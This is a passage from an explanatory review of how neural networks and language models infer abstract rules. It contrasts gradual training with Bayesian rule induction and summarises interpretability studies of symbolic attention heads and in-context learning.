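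CompressARC and the networks trained on one puzzle at a time meet that condition. They are nearly "untrained" in the strictest sense because their weights start with no prior learning, although their designs include much human knowledge. They solved between 20% and 36% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, and CompressARC solved about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. The average person solves about 60% of each. A network can evidently learn some rules from a single puzzle, while people also draw on years of experience.

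Training on other puzzles may also greatly reduce how much a network has to change for each new one. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck describe a later version of VARC that had been trained this way. It solved a significant fraction of the test by adjusting only the numbers that represent the current puzzle, with all its other weights fixed.

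## How does learning over many trials differ from finding a rule at once?

Training a network on PGM means making small changes to its weights, over more than a million puzzles, to reduce its mistakes on average. A person facing the grey matrix has only two complete rows to go on. Rule induction works within a single puzzle like this one, by comparing possible rules with the panels and dropping those that don't fit.

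### Two ways to use evidence

Supervised training reduces a network's average loss over $N$ puzzles:

$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_w(a_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $x_i$ is a puzzle and $a_i$ is its right answer. Each update moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

The step size, $\eta$, is deliberately small because a large change to suit one puzzle could spoil the network's answers to others. A relation therefore usually has to recur in many puzzles before it has much effect on the network.

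In rule induction, the solver starts with a set of candidate rules and gives each a probability, called its prior. After each row, it updates these probabilities with Bayes's rule:

$$P(r \mid \text{row}) = \frac{P(\text{row} \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(\text{row} \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

The likelihood $P(\text{row} \mid r)$ is the probability of the row if rule $r$ is true. If the row is impossible under a rule, that rule's probability drops to zero at once, however high it was before.

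### Counting shapes in the grey matrix

The grey matrix has 1, 2 and 3 shapes in the top row, 2, 3 and 4 in the middle row, and 3, 4 and a gap in the bottom row. Suppose the numbers can run from 1 to 9 and the solver considers three possibilities equally probable: "add one", "first plus second" and "no rule". With no rule, the third number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 9. The likelihood here is the probability of each row's third number, given its first two.

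| | "Add one" | "First plus second" | "No rule" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood of the 3 in the top row | 1 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Probability after the top row | 9/19 (47%) | 9/19 (47%) | 1/19 (5%) |
| Likelihood of the 4 in the middle row | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Probability after the middle row | 81/82 (99%) | 0 | 1/82 (1%) |

The solver is now about 99% sure that the missing panel has five shapes. One row was enough to eliminate addition.

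This calculation leaves out some evidence, because "add one" also predicts the second number in a row and addition doesn't. Only seven rows of numbers from 1 to 9 fit "add one", while 36 fit addition and 729 are possible with no rule. If the solver used the likelihood of the whole row, treating all rows that fit a rule as equally likely, "add one" would already have a probability of 83% after the top row.

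A solver that might have miscounted the shapes should not reduce any rule's probability to zero, but it would still move most of the probability away from addition after one contradiction.

### Where the candidates come from

The panels don't supply the list of rules. If "add one" were not on the list, the same two rows would leave only "no rule", and the solver would have one chance in nine of guessing the number. The result also depends on the priors. A solver that initially considered "no rule" a thousand times more probable than "add one" would give "add one" a probability of only 7.5% after both rows.

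Sometimes the two complete rows fit more than one rule, such as "add one" and "add one, but never go above four". A solver then needs a prior that favours simpler rules to choose between them.

An adult seeing a matrix for the first time already has a list of candidate rules and a prior over them, both shaped by earlier learning. BETTERAVEN got its list from its designers. Finding a rule from two rows can be fast because much of the work was done beforehand, so it differs from training partly in when the learning happens.

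### Training a network to infer rules

Supervised training can produce a network that updates its guesses in this way. Suppose a network trains on a long series of number puzzles, predicting the third number in each row. A third of the puzzles follow "add one", a third follow addition, and a third have no rule. The first two numbers in each row are chosen the same way in all three cases.

It can't succeed by memorising what follows "2, 3", because the answer depends on the rule. Its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each number actually comes next. If a puzzle's first row is 1, 2, 3 and its second begins 2, 3, the probability that the next number is 4 is

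$$P(4) = \frac{9}{19}\times 1 + \frac{9}{19}\times 0 + \frac{1}{19}\times\frac{1}{9} = \frac{82}{171} \approx 48\%$$

The probability of 5 is also 48%, and the other seven numbers share the rest. These are exactly the Bayesian solver's predictions. Training pushes the network towards them even though nobody programs Bayes's rule into it.

After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the numbers the network calculates from its input change as new rows arrive. The weights take the place of the list and the prior. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the same connection in reinforcement learning, where training on a mixture of tasks gives a network a "prior" over tasks. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

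Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the idea to language models. The parts of a document usually have something in common, and a model has to infer what they share to predict the text well. When a prompt contains several solved examples, the model can infer their shared concept in the same way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from artificial settings to large models.

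Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt. But the order of the examples affected the results, whereas swapping the two rows in the grey matrix calculation would not change the final probabilities. Real networks therefore probably only approximate this kind of inference.

### What the training data need

Most training data are not organized as a series of puzzles with changing rules. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which features of ordinary data lead a network to learn from its prompt. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each.

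Chan and colleagues trained a network on sequences of eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by storing the labels in its weights. In some sequences, which they call "bursty", the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead find its label in the prompt.

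Two tests separated these strategies. To test in-context learning, the researchers showed the network four examples each of two characters it had never trained on, randomly labelled 0 and 1, so stored labels could not help. To test learning in the weights, they asked about a familiar character that did not appear in the prompt.

In-context learning became stronger when more of the training sequences were bursty, when there were 1,600 characters instead of 100, when a character's label varied between sequences, and when the drawings of each character varied more. The more varied drawings made the characters harder to recognise, which apparently hurt memorisation more than it hurt learning from the prompt.

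These changes usually weakened learning in the weights. Some networks used the prompt at first and relied more on their weights as training went on. However, a network could learn well both from the prompt and in its weights if a few characters were very common and most were rare. The best balance came when a character's frequency was roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the second most common appeared half as often as the most common. Word frequencies in many languages follow a similar pattern.

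PGM resembles the conditions that favoured memorisation, because it has only 29 triples and repeats each one tens of thousands of times. This may help explain why networks trained on PGM did badly on new attributes, but Chan and colleagues varied characters and labels, not rules, so their finding may not apply here.

### A new language in every puzzle

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on puzzles whose rules kept changing. Each puzzle used a small invented language in which words stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. For example, if "wif" means a red circle, "lug" a blue one, and "lug fep" three blue ones, then "wif fep" should mean three red ones.

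A program generated a new random grammar for each training puzzle. The network, an ordinary transformer, received solved examples and had to translate a new phrase. Because word meanings changed between puzzles, the network had to learn how to work them out from the examples. Lake and Baroni then froze its weights and gave it the same test that 25 people took, with 14 solved examples and 10 new phrases.

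| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All new phrases | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Phrases with longer answers than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |

The close match is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni deliberately included human-like mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people made them. The answers to which the network gave the highest probability are better evidence of what it could infer. In the most successful of ten training runs, those answers were all correct, and that network could also infer some rules that had not appeared in its training.

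A transformer without this varied training was much worse at predicting people's answers, so the network's design was not enough by itself. But the test grammar resembled the training grammars, so the network had practised this kind of puzzle extensively, although with different words. Lake and Baroni say they were modelling adults' skill, not how people acquire it.

### Abstract variables inside language models

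Language models train on varied text instead of a designed stream of puzzles. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined how such models find a simple rule. Taylor Webb, who led the digit-matrix study of GPT-3, was a co-author.

Their main task used two rules, ABA and ABB. Here is an ABA problem with ordinary words in place of the random ones they used:

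```
lamp    river   lamp
cloud   seven   cloud
stone   green   ...
```

The answer is "stone". The words are unrelated, so a model can't rely on which words usually go together. Psychologists have used the same kind of pattern to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was right 95% of the time after two examples.

Yang and colleagues studied the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found three groups that work in sequence:

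1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within each example. When the third word matches the first, they mark its role as A, whatever the word is.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the roles in the complete examples to predict that the next word will also be an A.
3. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, find the word with that role in the unfinished line, which is "stone".

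The researchers tested this account by copying activity from one prompt into another. This version has a single example to keep it short:

| Prompt | Complete example | Unfinished line | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp river lamp | stone green | stone |
| ABB | river lamp lamp | green stone | stone |

The answer to both prompts is "stone", which has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. Suppose a researcher copies a head's output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output represents the word "stone", the answer should stay the same. If it represents role B, the answer should change to "green", which is wrong for both original prompts. Copying the outputs of a fairly small set of heads shifted the model towards the word expected if those outputs represent roles.

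Switching off the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to nearly zero. The researchers had to switch off almost all of the other heads to get the same drop. They also trained a simple program to tell ABA from ABB using the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads. It was over 98% accurate on problems with entirely different words.

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models they tested. GPT-2 models did badly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues also found the three stages in letter-string problems and word analogies, though the individual heads differed more for word analogies.

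This is strong evidence that some language models calculate roles that carry over to new words. The heads' outputs kept some information about the particular words, so the roles are not perfectly abstract. The task is also much easier than a matrix, because ABA and ABB require only detecting that two things are the same, which is not enough to solve a progression.

### One replication and one challenge

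*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) found the same three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, and tracked how they changed as the prompt included more examples. Gemma solved 17% of ABA problems after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten. Mostly the same attention heads were active throughout, but their effects grew by a factor of up to eight.

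Wessel then copied the activity of these heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with fewer. Accuracy rose from 17% to 88% with one example and from 1% to 56% with none. With no examples, the model completed the same unfinished line with an A or a B, depending on which rule the copied activity came from. The weights therefore already encoded how to follow either rule, and the examples strengthened the signal for one of them.

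This resembles choosing from a list of candidates, but slowly. If the rule could only be ABA or ABB, an ideal solver would need just one example to identify it. Gemma's training presumably gave it many other possible continuations, which may be why it needed more examples.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) question how abstract such signals are. They studied function vectors, which combine the outputs of the heads that most affect how a model carries out a task. Yang and colleagues had found that these heads were essentially the same as their symbolic induction heads.

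Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen models word relations, such as opposites, in three formats: English questions, questions in another language, and multiple choice. For the same relation, the function vector from open questions was almost unrelated to the one from multiple choice. Adding the "opposite" vector from English questions to a prompt ending in "salty" made "sweet" much more probable. The vector from multiple-choice questions instead made the model more likely to produce an opening bracket, because the answer options had begun with one. Other attention heads represented the relation more consistently across formats, but they had less influence on the answers.

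The two findings are compatible, because Yang and colleagues changed the words and Opiełka and colleagues changed the format. A model's internal representation of a rule may work for any words but only in one question format. People can usually recognise the same rule in a new layout. The failures of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in a digit matrix would fit this explanation, though nobody has examined those models' internal activity on that task.

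Findings about order also conflict. Yang and colleagues found the three stages in letter-string problems that involve the next or previous letter. But *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports no stable representation of "next" or "previous" across formats. The evidence from ABA may therefore not extend to progressions in a matrix, which depend on these ideas.

Other work supports the broader claim that networks can learn symbol-like structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) replaced the internal representations of several networks, including seven language models, with ones built from an explicit formula that pairs each item with a role, and the networks behaved almost as before. The researchers also moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in a model's representation of "the clever doctor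 helped the lawyer", and the model answered as if the lawyer were clever.

### Growing a rule-finder from random weights

Researchers can't tell from a pretrained language model which part of its training produced these mechanisms. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained small networks from random weights on ABA and ABB problems, with ordinary supervised learning.

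Researchers measured a "flip rate", how often the network switched to the other rule's answer when they replaced the internal signal for one role with the signal for the other. A high flip rate means that the network's answer depends on an abstract role.

| What varied | Less varied training | Flip rate | More varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
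| Words in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of words that always had the same role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last row is the most informative because all the networks in that experiment were almost perfect on ordinary test problems. When every word had the same role throughout training, a network could learn which words were "A words" and which were "B words", then check which group the third word belonged to, so it never had to compare the words in the example.

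Li and Webb exposed this shortcut by reversing the groups at test time. Networks with a 100-word vocabulary failed if every word had a fixed role in training. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed even with fixed roles, probably because learning one rule was easier than learning a role for every word.

Some networks with small vocabularies began with a statistical solution and developed abstract roles only long after their accuracy had levelled off. A network can therefore eventually learn a rule through repetition, although it learns one sooner from varied examples.

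The design of the network mattered less. Even a network without attention, which passes all the words through a few layers, reached a flip rate of 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. These networks learned to make the comparisons that earlier designs based on the relational bottleneck had built in. However, Chan and colleagues found that only transformers learned from the prompt on their data, while older recurrent networks did not, so architecture may matter for some tasks and not others.

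Li and Webb reproduced only part of the mechanism found in large models. Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads, and applied the rule by a different method. Li and Webb suggest that training on more kinds of rule might produce the missing heads.

### Are the two kinds of learning opposed?

Learning over many trials may work against finding a rule at once, because a network can reduce its loss without ever learning to infer a rule. Chan and colleagues' networks often gained one ability at the expense of the other, and Li and Webb's networks could reach near-perfect accuracy with a word list. More practice on the same few relations may only make a network better at those relations.

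But the same experiments show that supervised training can build a system that infers rules. Li and Webb's networks acquired every abstract role through small weight changes over many examples. Lake and Baroni's network learned new words from 14 examples only because it had first trained on many other languages. Learning over many trials is a different computation from inferring a rule at once, but it can produce a network that does the latter if the training tasks vary enough that memorised answers don't work.

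Even the PGM networks combined learning over many trials with finding a rule at once to some extent, because training gave them a short list of rules and they had to select the ones that applied to each test puzzle. CompressARC combines them differently, using gradual weight changes to find the rule of a single puzzle.

The view that training builds inference is therefore better supported than the view that the two are opposed.

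### How to tell them apart

Accuracy on familiar puzzles doesn't show whether a solver learned an association or inferred a rule, as Li and Webb's fixed-role networks demonstrate. A better test uses a puzzle where the two lead to different answers. In the grey matrix, counting and the correct rule both give 5 after "3, 4". Changing the middle row from 2, 3, 4 to 2, 3, 5 would rule out "add one" but fit addition (2 + 3 = 5). A solver that uses the rows should then answer 7, while one that relies on the familiar sequence 3, 4, 5 would still choose 5.

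A language model's probabilities would show how quickly it switches. An ideal solver that gave the three candidates equal priors would consider "add one" and addition equally likely after the top row alone. After the changed middle row, it would give addition a probability of 81/82. A model that needed many more such rows would be using the evidence much less efficiently.

Changing a puzzle's symbols is another useful test of whether a model has found the rule, since a rule about relations should still apply. *A2RBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5's score on a set of abstract puzzles dropped by 17.7% when the symbols were replaced. GPT-5 evidently depended partly on familiar symbols, but it kept most of its score. The paper also reports that some models reached right answers through surface patterns or an inferior rule.

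Looking inside the network can help when its answers don't show whether it inferred a rule. A network can also learn from a prompt by lookup; *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces heads in three small models that find earlier examples of the same class and read off their label. Swapping the internal signal that represents a rule, as Yang and colleagues did, can distinguish this kind of lookup from the use of an abstract role. But *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) warns that an intervention can work, and even replicate, without showing that the signal is the same in every format. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the intervention with new words, layouts and kinds of puzzle.

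None of these tests shows where a solver got its candidate rules. A model that switches its answer to 7 has used the rows, but it may have learned the addition rule from arithmetic lessons or from a million practice matrices.
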